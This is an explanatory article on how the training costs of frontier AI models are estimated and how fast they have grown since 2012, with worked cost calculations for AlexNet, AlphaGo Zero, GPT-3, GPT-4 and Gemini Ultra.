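# How fast the cost of training frontier AI models has grown since 2012

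## What does a training-cost figure measure?

The training cost of an AI model is the price of the computation that turns an untrained network into a working one. During a training run, the developer's computers feed data through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. These computers use specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or, at Google, its own tensor processing units (TPUs). A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The modern series of cost estimates starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Published estimates of the growth rate since then range from about 1.6 to about 3.5 times a year.

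Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, so nearly every available figure is an estimate that outside researchers calculate from chip counts, running times and prices. Many come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. The best-known growth rate, 2.4 times a year since 2016, comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Epoch AI and Stanford University. The study defines a "frontier" model as one that, at release, ranked among the ten models trained with the most compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

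Two honest estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more, because they put a price on different things.

### The final run and the work before it

Most published figures cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), such figures leave out experiments and failed runs, data collection and cleaning, staff, maintenance, later fine-tuning for particular products, and running the model for users.

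The omitted computation is large. From a handful of cases, Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, add at least 14 percent to the compute of its main run, not counting failures. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, put their total at roughly twice the largest run. The final run of BLOOM, an open language model that a research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, used about 37 percent of the project's energy, which implies a total of 2.7 times the run. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that experimentation can in some cases take ten times the resources of the final model.

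Final training runs are an even smaller share of a company's whole research compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of released models' final runs with everything the developer spent on research compute. The final runs came to 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and to 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. These shares are compatible with the multiplier of 2.2, because Cottier and colleagues count the compute that went towards one model, while Denain and Wu's total also includes basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released. Neither comparison includes wages. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of the four models whose development Cottier and colleagues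 costed in full.

The cost of training a model differs from the cost of developing it, so comparing one model's training cost with another's development cost is useless.

### Three prices for one run

Even for the final training run alone, three definitions of cost are in use. Acquisition cost depends on the number of chips used, and the other two depend on chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour).

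Acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the hardware on which the run took place:

*acquisition cost = installed cost per chip × number of chips*

To estimate the installed cost of a GPU, Cottier and colleagues multiply its price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network that links the servers. They leave out the building and its power supply.

Amortized cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, and the headline figures in the same study add electricity:

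*amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 + energy*

AI hardware loses value at a continuous rate of about 0.322 a year, which can be divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, to get an hourly rate. The yearly rate is based on how quickly GPU price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, has improved. That improvement has been about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10 is 0.322. An old chip loses value even if it works as well as ever, because a buyer could now get the same speed for less. A chip that starts a training run one year after purchase is worth about 72 percent of its original price.

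Cloud-price cost treats the developer as a tenant:

*cloud-price cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour*

The rental price includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit, and it is negotiable. The quotes that Cottier and colleagues got from cloud companies were well below the public list prices, so they used the listed price for a three-year commitment as their default.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, waits a year, and then trains one model on all of them for 90 days. Servers and networking bring the installed cost to about $50,000 per chip, and the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. Assume that rated power is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, average draw is 75 percent of that, cooling and power distribution add 10 percent, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Assume also a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the general level for Nvidia's H100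 according to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's computing costs for 2024.

| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | 10,000 × $50,000 | $500 million |
| Amortized cost | $36,200 × (21.6 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322, plus $1.9 million for energy | $31 million |
| Cloud-price cost | 21.6 million × $2 | $43 million |

The acquisition cost is sixteen times the amortized cost for the same run. Real cases show a similar gap. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million and a hardware acquisition cost of $800 million. The gap depends heavily on the length of the run. If the invented run lasted only 30 days, the amortized and cloud-price figures would fall to a third, but the acquisition cost would stay the same because the company would still have to buy the cluster. Acquisition cost therefore measures the capital a developer needs before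 it can begin. It is a poor measure of what one model used up, because the chips go on to other work afterwards.

Amortized and cloud-price figures are closer together. In the sample of Cottier and colleagues, the cloud-price figure is about twice the amortized one on average. In the invented case it is 1.4 times, but that ratio depends on the rental price. Epoch AI's plausible range for an H100-hour is $1.50 to $3, which would put the cloud-price cost between $32 million and $65 million. The better definition depends on who owned the machines. Google trains on its own chips, so a rental price overstates its costs. OpenAI owned hardly any computing hardware in 2024 and rented what it used, so its actual expense that year was something like a rental price.

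The definition of amortized cost also varies. The 2023 Epoch AI report counts only the chips and spreads their purchase price evenly over two years of use. For the hypothetical cluster, 90 days out of 730 at a price of $250 million again comes to $31 million. The two results match only because the older method's faster write-off happens to offset its omission of the servers, the network and the electricity.

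Often nobody outside the company knows the chip-hours, so estimators work them out from training compute. Denain and Wu divide the FLOP of a run by the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in practice. This step adds a lot of uncertainty, because they treat both 15 and 35 percent utilisation as plausible for the main phase of training. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second costs about $16 million at 35 percent utilisation and about $37 million at 15 percent.

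### Growth rates and the line behind them

Researchers state the same growth in three ways. The growth factor is the number by which cost multiplies in a year. Growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. The doubling time in months is 12 × log(2) / log(growth factor). Growth of 2.4 times a year is therefore 0.38 OOMs per year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months, which Cottier and colleagues report as 9.

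| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.20 | 18 months | 10 times |
| 2.4 times | 0.38 | 9.5 months | 80 times |
| 3.5 times | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 525 times |

The last column shows why seemingly small disagreements matter. An industry whose training budgets grow tenfold in five years would be very different from one whose budgets grow five-hundredfold.

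Researchers estimate the growth rate with a log-linear regression. They plot the logarithm of each model's cost against its publication date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. For example, three models that cost $1 million in 2018, $5 million in 2020 and $40 million in 2022 have logarithms of 6.0, 6.7 and 7.6. The best line through them rises by 0.40 a year, which means that cost multiplies by 2.5 each year. Using logarithms keeps the most expensive runs from dominating the fit, because a model that costs twice the trend counts as much as one that costs half the trend.

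The trend line tracks a typical model in the sample, not the most expensive one, and its slope depends on which models the researcher included. The usual confidence interval accounts for part of this dependence. In 2023, Epoch AI drew 1,000 random resamples from its list of systems, refitted the line to each, and reported the range that held the middle 90 percent of the slopes. Such an interval reflects chance variation in which systems are on the list, but not a mistaken assumption shared by every estimate.

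Both studies also adjust for inflation. The 2023 report uses 2020 dollars, and Cottier and colleagues use 2023 dollars. Inflation of 3 percent a year would have little effect on the measured growth rate, raising it from 2.4 to 2.47 times a year in unadjusted dollars. It would distort comparisons of cost levels more. Over ten years, it would make a late run look a third more expensive than an early one that used the same resources.

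### How far off a single estimate can be

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their cost figures by repeatedly drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. For amortized cost plus energy, the 90 percent range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. Applying the GPU range to the invented $31 million run above gives $9 million to $124 million. Acquisition cost is less uncertain, at 0.5 to 2 times for GPUs and 0.2 to 4 times for TPUs, mainly because calculating it doesn't require the chip-hours, which are themselves uncertain by a factor of three.

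TPU costs are harder to estimate because Google has never sold the chips, so they have no purchase price. For the fourth generation, the study takes a low figure of about $2,200 a chip, based on a guess at the manufacturing cost, and a high figure of about $12,100, the price of an equivalent GPU. It then uses their geometric mean, roughly $5,200. The 2023 Epoch AI report used a rougher method and found a similar spread for GPU-trained systems, 0.2 to 5 times the estimate.

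These ranges are judgements about inputs, so it matters whether the method gives the right answer where the cost is known. Cottier and colleagues could test it on two such cases, but neither provides a clear test.

The first is BLOOM. Its developers' paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and used 1,082,990 chip-hours; Cottier and colleagues use a chip-hour figure 7 percent higher. They estimate a cost of $2 million at cloud prices and an amortized cost of $0.8 million or $0.9 million (their study gives both). The reported cost is a €3 million grant for the entire project. If the final run used 37 percent of the money, as it did of the energy, it cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates and closer to the amortized one.

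That is encouraging, but the "true" figure is itself partly an estimate, and the developers weren't sure of it. In *Training cost estimate*, an edit to the model's public page, project member teven replaced an earlier "$7-15M" with the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. At 37 percent of that, the final run comes to somewhere between $0.7 million and $1.9 million. The amortized estimate is near the bottom of that range, and the cloud-price estimate is just above the top.

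The second case is OPT-175B. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained it on 992 A100s over two months, with at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. They mention a cost of $2,500 an hour in their logbook. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 793.5 hours of training and get $1.98 million. Their own cloud-price estimate is $1.5 million, 25 percent too low, and their amortized estimate is $700,000, 65 percent too low. The amortized estimate is too low partly because it measures the hardware's loss of value to an owner, while the $1.98 million is a rental bill, since the run took place on Microsoft's cloud according to Lockwood in *OPT-175B*.

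This check may have a larger problem, because the 793.5 hours seem to include only computing time. The model's 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP would take exactly that long on 1,024 chips at the reported speed. Lockwood counts 63 calendar days from start to finish and says the cluster was productive for 52 to 59 percent of that time. If Meta also paid $2,500 an hour during the stoppages, the bill was nearer $3.8 million, and even the cloud-price estimate covered only 40 percent of it.

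Both cases still fall within or close to the stated range for GPU-trained models. But they are two A100 runs from 2021 and 2022 that cost a few million dollars at most, so they can't show whether the estimates are accurate for TPU runs or for runs a hundred times larger.

### Why growth rates survive bad estimates, and when they don't

People trust the growth rate to the first decimal, even though single figures can be wrong by a factor of four, because the rate is the slope of a line on a logarithmic plot. If every estimate in a series is half the true cost, every point sits 0.3 too low, and the line drops by 0.3 without changing slope. Errors that differ at random from model to model scatter the points around the line and mostly widen the interval. Epoch AI tested the effect of random errors in 2023 by multiplying each system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and the bounds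 of the growth rate moved by no more than 0.01 OOM.

Cottier and colleagues ran similar tests on their own assumptions. When they lowered the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, estimated costs fell by 15 percent on average. Raising it to 0.18 increased costs by 10 percent, and an extreme rate of 0.30 increased them by 30 percent. None of these changes significantly affected the growth rate. The growth rate was also similar under two definitions of cost, at 2.5 times a year for cloud-price costs and 2.4 for amortized costs, although the cost levels differ by a factor of two.

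An error that changes over time distorts the measured growth rate. If the estimates are right at the start of an eight-year series but double the true cost by the end, they inflate measured growth by about 9 percent a year, so costs that grew 2.4 times a year appear to have grown 2.6 times. Utilisation is a plausible source of such drift. The 2023 report assumes 35 percent for every system, yet cites values as low as 20 percent for GPT-3 and 56.5 percent for Google's later LaMDA. If developers in general got better at keeping their chips busy, assuming a constant 35 percent understates the cost of early runs and overstates the cost of later ones, which makes measured growth too fast.

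Estimated TPU prices could make cost growth look slower than it was. Cottier and colleagues estimate that every TPU generation from 2015 to 2021 cost about $5,000 a chip, while the Nvidia chips in their price table rose from $5,000 at the end of 2014 to $15,000 in 2020. When they exclude the TPU-trained models, the growth rate rises from 2.4 to about 3 times a year. This also removes nearly half the sample, so the TPU prices may not be the only cause of the difference.

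## What did the landmark systems of 2012 to 2017 cost to train?

### AlexNet

AlexNet's cost is easy to work out because the whole run used just two graphics cards made for video games. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of the compute behind well-known AI systems, takes from AlexNet's own paper the detail that two Nvidia GTX 580 cards ran for five to six days. If the cards cost $500 each and lasted two years, six days of use cost 6/730 of $1,000, or about $8.

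The $500 is a reasonable assumption. According to the 2023 Epoch AI report, a dollar bought about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of peak GPU speed in 2017, and this figure doubles every 2.45 years. The same trend implies that a card as fast as the GTX 580 cost about $650 in 2012. At that price, the hardware cost of the run is $11, and at $1,000 a card it is only $16.

Electricity probably cost more than the wear on the cards. If the whole computer drew 700 watts, it used about 100 kilowatt-hours in six days, which would cost $13 at the 2020 US average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including wear on the cards, AlexNet's final run would then have cost about $21. Energy averaged only 9 percent of the cost of the later frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, because data-centre chips cost ten to thirty times as much as the gaming card assumed here.

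The running time is credible too, because OpenAI calculated AlexNet's training compute in two ways and got similar results. Multiplying the cards' speed by the running time, at 33 percent utilisation, gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations needed to train the network on 1.2 million images 90 times gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### From two cards to hundreds

Over the next four years, the largest runs grew from a few cards to several hundred. The table below is calculated from the hardware and running times that OpenAI lists for some well-known systems. The last column assumes that every card cost $5,000, the release price of Nvidia's K80, and lasted two years. That price is probably too high for the gaming cards (the Titans), and the estimate leaves out servers, networks and electricity.

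| System | Hardware and time | Card-hours | Wear on the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (image recognition, 2014) | 4 Titan Black, 15 days | 1,440 | $400 |
| Seq2Seq (translation, 2014) | 8 K20, 10 days | 1,920 | $550 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition, 2015) | 16 Titan X, 5 days | 1,920 | $550 |
| Xception (image recognition, 2016) | 60 K80, 30 days | 43,200 | $12,000 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design, 2016) | 800 K40, 28 days | 537,600 | $150,000 |
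| GNMT (translation, 2016) | 96 K80, 9 days, scaled up 32 times | 656,000 | $190,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that GNMT, the neural network Google built for its translation service, cost about $300,000 to train. That is over a thousand times what the trend line for GPU-trained systems predicts for September 2016. No other system in the GPU-trained sample cost more until GPT-3 in May 2020.

Most of that figure comes from one rough multiplier. The run with known hardware used 96 cards for nine days, which used up only about $6,000 of the cards' value. Google's production model was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but in one pass instead of ten, so it needed between 10 and 100 times the compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean of the two, about 32. Epoch AI's estimate must include a similar multiplier, because the nine-day run alone could not have cost close to $300,000. With a multiplier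 of 10, the estimate would fall to about $95,000, and with 100 it would rise to about $950,000.

### The AlphaGo series

The most expensive systems of the period played the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built four versions of its program AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes all four.

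| Version | Main result | Hardware during play | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | Human games, then games against itself |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Similar, with larger networks, over several months |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | Human games first, then Zero's method |
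| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | Only games against itself, for 40 days |

The hardware column covers the machines that played the matches. Training took far more, so cost estimates based on that column would be too low. One machine with four TPUs would have needed roughly 155 years to play Zero's training games, although Scientific American reported that its training "involved four TPUs".

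Epoch AI therefore starts from training compute and divides it by the compute that a dollar bought at the time. For late 2017 the calculation is:

*10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 0.35 utilisation × two years ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar*

By this method, each of the four versions set a new cost record, and AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million. The method uses no TPU prices and instead assumes that Google's chips gave the same value for money as an average GPU. They may have been better or worse value than that.

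### How AlphaGo Zero used its computers

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned by playing itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds according to Silver and colleagues. Each simulation followed a line of play to a new position, which the neural network then evaluated. Meanwhile, 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers trained the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search had favored. The improved network then played the next batch of games.

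DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The second lasted 40 days, used a network twice as deep and produced 29 million games. The dispute over AlphaGo Zero's cost concerns the second run.

Nearly all the computation in that run went into self-play. The 29 million games averaged 211 moves each, for a total of 6.1 billion moves. With 1,600 simulations per move, the network made 9.8 trillion evaluations. Learning processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions. Even if learning from a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, self-play used about 500 times as much computation as learning.

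### $1.5 million or $35 million?

The figure of $35 million comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). Since DeepMind's paper doesn't give the number of self-play machines, the post works it out from the games:

1. In the three-day run, 4.9 million games of 211 moves make about 1.03 billion moves.
2. One machine, at 0.4 seconds a move, makes 648,000 moves in three days. About 1,595 machines must therefore have been playing at once.
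3. With four TPUs in each machine, that is 6,380 TPUs. At a cloud price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, three days cost $2.99 million.
4. In the 40-day run, the deeper network needs about 0.8 seconds a move. The 29 million games then take 5.44 million TPU-hours, which cost $35.4 million.

Using 5.44 million TPU-hours in 40 days takes about 5,700 chips running around the clock. The post estimates what it would cost to replicate the experiment from outside Google, and says the rental rate probably includes a healthy margin. People who cite the figure as DeepMind's own spending leave out that it is a price for outsiders.

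The price of a chip-hour explains nearly the whole gap. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU cost Google $5,463, or 31 cents an hour over two years of constant use. That is about a twentieth of the cloud price.

| What the figure covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the TPUs at the cloud price | 5.44 million TPU-hours × $6.50 | $35.4 million |
| Buying the TPUs | 5,700 × $5,463 | $31 million |
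| Wear on the TPUs over a two-year life | 5.44 million TPU-hours × $0.31 | $1.7 million |
| Compute at average GPU prices | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | $1.5 million |
| Renting only the 64 GPUs that updated the network | 61,440 GPU-hours × $0.31 | $19,000 |

The third and fourth rows are nearly equal, though one is based on Google's chips and the other on average GPU prices. The fuller method of Cottier and colleagues gives a similar estimate of about $1.2 million before electricity, assuming that servers and networking double the price of each chip and that the chips had already lost two years of value when training began. A cloud discount can't close the gap. In 2022 Google offered 55 percent off a later TPU for a three-year commitment, according to Epoch AI, and the same discount here would still leave $16 million.

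The $6.50 cloud price may well have been for a faster product than the one Zero used. Zero's self-play ran on first-generation TPUs, and Google had released a second generation by March 2018, when the post appeared.

Both estimates include self-play. Epoch AI's $1.5 million estimate implies 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 34 billion FLOP for each of the 9.8 trillion evaluations, about what one pass through a network of that size requires. Counting only the learning step would give an estimate in the thousands of dollars, as the last row of the table shows.

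The number of TPUs is much less certain. The assumption of four chips per self-play machine comes from the hardware Zero used in matches, and Silver and colleagues don't say whether the self-play machines were built the same way. With one chip per machine, every TPU figure in the table would fall to a quarter: $8.8 million to rent, $7.7 million to buy and $0.4 million in wear. The estimate also omits some computation, but including it would raise the figures only slightly. DeepMind tested a new version of the network every 1,000 batches by playing 400 games against the best version so far, which adds about 1.2 million games, or 4 percent.

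Two statements from the time support different estimates of the number of chips. A 2017 Wired article, quoted by Epoch AI, reports DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis as saying that Zero trained on "hardware that cost the company as much as $35 million", which fits the purchase of about 5,700 chips. But OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost "single digit millions of dollars to purchase", which fits the smaller estimate. Hassabis was in a better position to know, but Epoch AI considers the Wired article relatively untrustworthy because it gives no direct source.

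One $35 million figure is therefore a rental bill and the other a purchase price, so the match is probably a coincidence, as Epoch AI also suspects. The report nevertheless uses the Wired article as evidence that the run cost at least half of the $35 million, about $17 million, assuming that other projects used the chips about as much as Zero did. This seems far too high, because it implies that the chips were worth nothing after 80 days of work. Under the two-year life that the report applies to every other system, the 40-day run would use up $1.9 million of a $35 million purchase.

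There are better reasons to think $1.5 million is too low. Epoch AI's compute-based method gives about half the cost of its method based on actual chip prices, and Epoch suspects the true costs are about twice the higher figure. Those two corrections would raise the estimate for Zero to $6 million. The report also cites a $2.8 million estimate by researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who used the same compute figure but assumed fewer operations per dollar. The run probably cost Google between one and a few million dollars. An outsider who rented the same chips by the hour could have paid ten times as much.

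### Why self-play cost so much

AlexNet trained on 1.2 million existing images, each shown 90 times, for a total of 108 million passes through the network. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own training examples, and for every position it recorded, its search used the network to evaluate up to 1,600 others. This took 9.8 trillion evaluations in total, about 90,000 times AlexNet's number of passes, and each used a much larger network.

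Self-play also made it possible to spend the money quickly. According to OpenAI, large runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns. In ordinary training, GPUs split each batch of examples and must combine their results before the next step, so a larger cluster doesn't speed up learning in proportion. Games of Go don't depend on one another, so thousands of machines can play at once and send in their results when they finish. Neural Architecture Search was expensive for a similar reason, since it trained 12,800 small networks to find the best design.

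After three days of training, the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then chose to train a larger version for 40 days, which beat AlphaGo Master and, by the blog post's arithmetic, cost twelve times as much. Google made its own chips, so training cost it less than the cloud price suggests. At 31 cents per TPU-hour, the three-day run cost about $140,000 and the 40-day run $1.7 million.

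By Epoch AI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero held the cost record for about four years, until the language models Megatron-Turing NLG ($2.1 million, late 2021) and PaLM ($3.2 million, 2022) passed it. Earlier records had lasted two years or less. AlphaGo Zero cost about 5,000 times the trend-line value for its date, compared with about 50 times for PaLM. Such an early outlier makes later growth among the largest systems look slower.

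How long Zero held the record depends on its actual cost, which is uncertain. The same method gives an estimate of about $700,000 for GPT-3, from May 2020. If Zero cost Google half of the estimated $1.5 million, GPT-3 roughly matched it, and the record lasted less than three years. If Zero cost twice the estimate, only PaLM broke the record.

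## Where do the cost figures for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from?

Since 2020, the best-known training costs have been those of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and Google's Gemini Ultra (2023). Outside researchers calculated nearly all of these figures. The exception comes from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't explain what the figure covered.

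### GPT-3 at cloud prices

The usual figure for GPT-3, $4.6 million, comes from a 2020 blog post by the chief science officer of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, asks what the final run would cost on rented Nvidia V100s, the type of chip OpenAI used:

*3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 355 years on one chip*

*355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 per hour ≈ $4.66 million*

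GPT-3's training compute is well established. OpenAI disclosed that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Li had to choose the price and the speed. The price was Lambda's, and it was the lowest Li could find for a three-year commitment. The $4.6 million is therefore what a Lambda customer would have paid for the same computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, on terms that neither company published.

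Li's speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second is realistic, even though Li calls it "theoretical" and real training never reaches a chip's theoretical speed. It is the V100's limit without its tensor cores, the circuits that make it fast at training neural networks. With them, the limit is 112 trillion by Li's figures and 125 trillion by those of Cottier and colleagues. GPT-3's utilisation was about 20 percent, according to a value that Epoch AI cites, and 20 percent of 125 trillion is 25 trillion. At that speed, Li's method gives $5.2 million, so the simplification had little effect on the estimate.

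In TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, Li calls his calculation "extremely simplified" and says the real run cost more, because chips in a cluster lose time communicating with one another.

The same article has a much higher figure, $11.5 million to $27.6 million, which it describes as the cost of research and development. It uses one expert's estimate that the research before a final run costs 1.5 to 5 times as much as the run itself. For a $4.6 million run, that research would cost $6.9 million to $23 million, and adding the cost of the run gives the article's range. The whole project would then have cost 2.5 to 6 times as much as the final run. Cottier and colleagues later settled on 1.2 to 4 times.

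### GPT-3 at hardware prices

The 2023 report by Epoch AI has two much lower figures for GPT-3, $0.7 million and $1.1 million. Both cover only the depreciation of the chips, assuming a two-year life and 35 percent utilisation.

The $1.1 million estimate uses the V100's actual price. Under those assumptions, one V100 performs about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in its lifetime, so training GPT-3 used up the equivalent of 114 chips, at an implied price of a little under $10,000 each. The $0.7 million estimate instead uses the average price-performance of all GPUs in 2020. It is lower because Nvidia charged more for data-centre chips than for gaming cards of the same speed.

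Li's figure is about four times the $1.1 million. A factor of 2.7 comes from the hourly price of a chip. Lambda charged $1.50 per hour, while a chip that costs $9,700 and lasts two years loses 55 cents of value per hour. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from speed, since 35 percent utilisation means 44 trillion FLOP per second instead of Li's 28 trillion.

Li's estimate of speed was more accurate. If GPT-3 ran at 20 percent utilisation, the cost of wear on the chips rises from $1.1 million to $1.9 million. Electricity adds about $167,000, based on an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

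Cottier and colleagues get a similar figure using a different method. They estimate the amortized hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, and dividing that by their median multiplier of 2.2 gives $1.8 million for the final run. Their $4 million is close to Li's $4.6 million only by coincidence, because it includes all the experiments and is based on how much value the hardware would lose for an owner.

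### The AI Index figures

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives training costs at cloud prices of $4.3 million for GPT-3, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra.

Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the work on these estimates. They started with 138 large models released since September 2015 and found enough information to estimate the training cost of 48. They took rental prices from archived Amazon, Microsoft and Google web pages, using the three-year commitment price from about two months before training began. When they had no such price for the developer's cloud provider, they used the closest substitute, such as the price of the same chip on another date or from another provider.

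The other published estimates run from $930 for the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind nearly all later language models, to $12.4 million for Google's PaLM in 2022. Cost did not rise with every new model. Meta's Llama 2 70B came out in 2023, the same year as GPT-4, and cost an estimated $3.9 million to train.

The AI Index gives these costs to the last dollar, such as $78,352,034 for GPT-4, but the exact digits only result from multiplying estimates together. The estimate of GPT-4's chip-hours could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and that alone allows a cost anywhere from $26 million to $235 million.

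### What Altman said about GPT-4

Altman made his remark at an MIT event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. According to Kundu, in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone asked Altman about speculation that training the model had cost $100 million, and he answered that it cost more but did not elaborate.

The $100 million figure therefore came from the rumour, and Altman said only that it was too low. In Kundu's account, neither the questioner nor Altman distinguished the cost of the final training run from that of the rest of the project, or the cost of renting machines from that of buying them.

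Reports soon dropped this context. The week after the event, Fortune (2023) said that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million", omitting the "more than". Stanford HAI, linking to a report in Wired, writes that Altman mentioned a training cost of over $100 million, then gives its own estimate of $78 million on the same page without commenting on the difference.

### How GPT-4 can cost $40 million, $78 million and $800 million

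Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million and a purchase price of $800 million for GPT-4. Both figures are compatible with the AI Index's $78 million.

OpenAI has not published the type or number of chips it used to train GPT-4, or the length of the run. But the estimates are consistent with each other if it used Nvidia A100s for about 90 days. By the study's method, a new A100 with its share of the servers and network cost about $30,600, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 of them. The study counts depreciation from August 2020, three months after the A100's release. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so by that count the chips were about 1.75 years old when a 90-day run began.

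| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cluster when new | 26,000 × $30,600 | $800 million |
| Value when training began | 57 percent of $800 million | $455 million |
| Wear during the run | $455 million × 0.322 × 90/365 | $36 million |
| Rental of the same chips | 56 million chip-hours × $1.40 | $79 million |

Hardware wear and a few million dollars of electricity together come to about $40 million. The hourly price of $1.40 is inferred from the AI Index figure under these assumptions.

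Altman's answer is harder to reconcile with the estimates, because $40 million and $78 million are both below $100 million. The study's estimate for the whole project is closer. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million, about 2.2 times the cost of the final run. This excludes electricity and staff.

Another $10 million would be enough to pass Altman's threshold. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. The study assumes that the typical contributor spent 20 percent of a full-time job on the model, equivalent to about 57 full-time people, and that typical pay, including equity, was $330,000 a year. That comes to $19 million a year, so about six months of staff time would cover the $10 million.

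GPT-4's total development cost was probably well above $100 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total for the four models whose development costs Cottier and colleagues estimated. If the $90 million for GPT-4's hardware was a similar share, its total was between $140 million and $190 million.

Altman may have meant something narrower, such as the cost of the final run at rental prices. In that case, the AI Index figure is too low by more than a fifth, which is well within its uncertainty. His answer of "more than" $100 million is also consistent with the purchase price of $800 million, so it rules out very little and doesn't show that the $40 million estimate is wrong.

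The agreement among the other figures is also weak evidence that they are right. Cottier and Rahman worked on both the AI Index and the later study, which use the same kind of information about the training run. If the chip-hours were wrong, the $40 million, $78 million and $90 million estimates would all be off in the same direction.

Little of the information about GPT-4 came from OpenAI, which published the end date of training and the list of contributors but not the model's size. Fortune (2024) found reports ranging from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. For *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues took hardware and training time from developers where they could and otherwise from press or industry reports they considered credible. Their chip-hours for GPT-4 therefore rest on reporting and inference that OpenAI has not confirmed.

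### Why Gemini Ultra has two such different prices

The cloud-price figure is about twice the amortized one for GPT-4 and more than six times the amortized one for Gemini Ultra ($191 million against $30 million). The difference comes from the price of the chips, because Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs.

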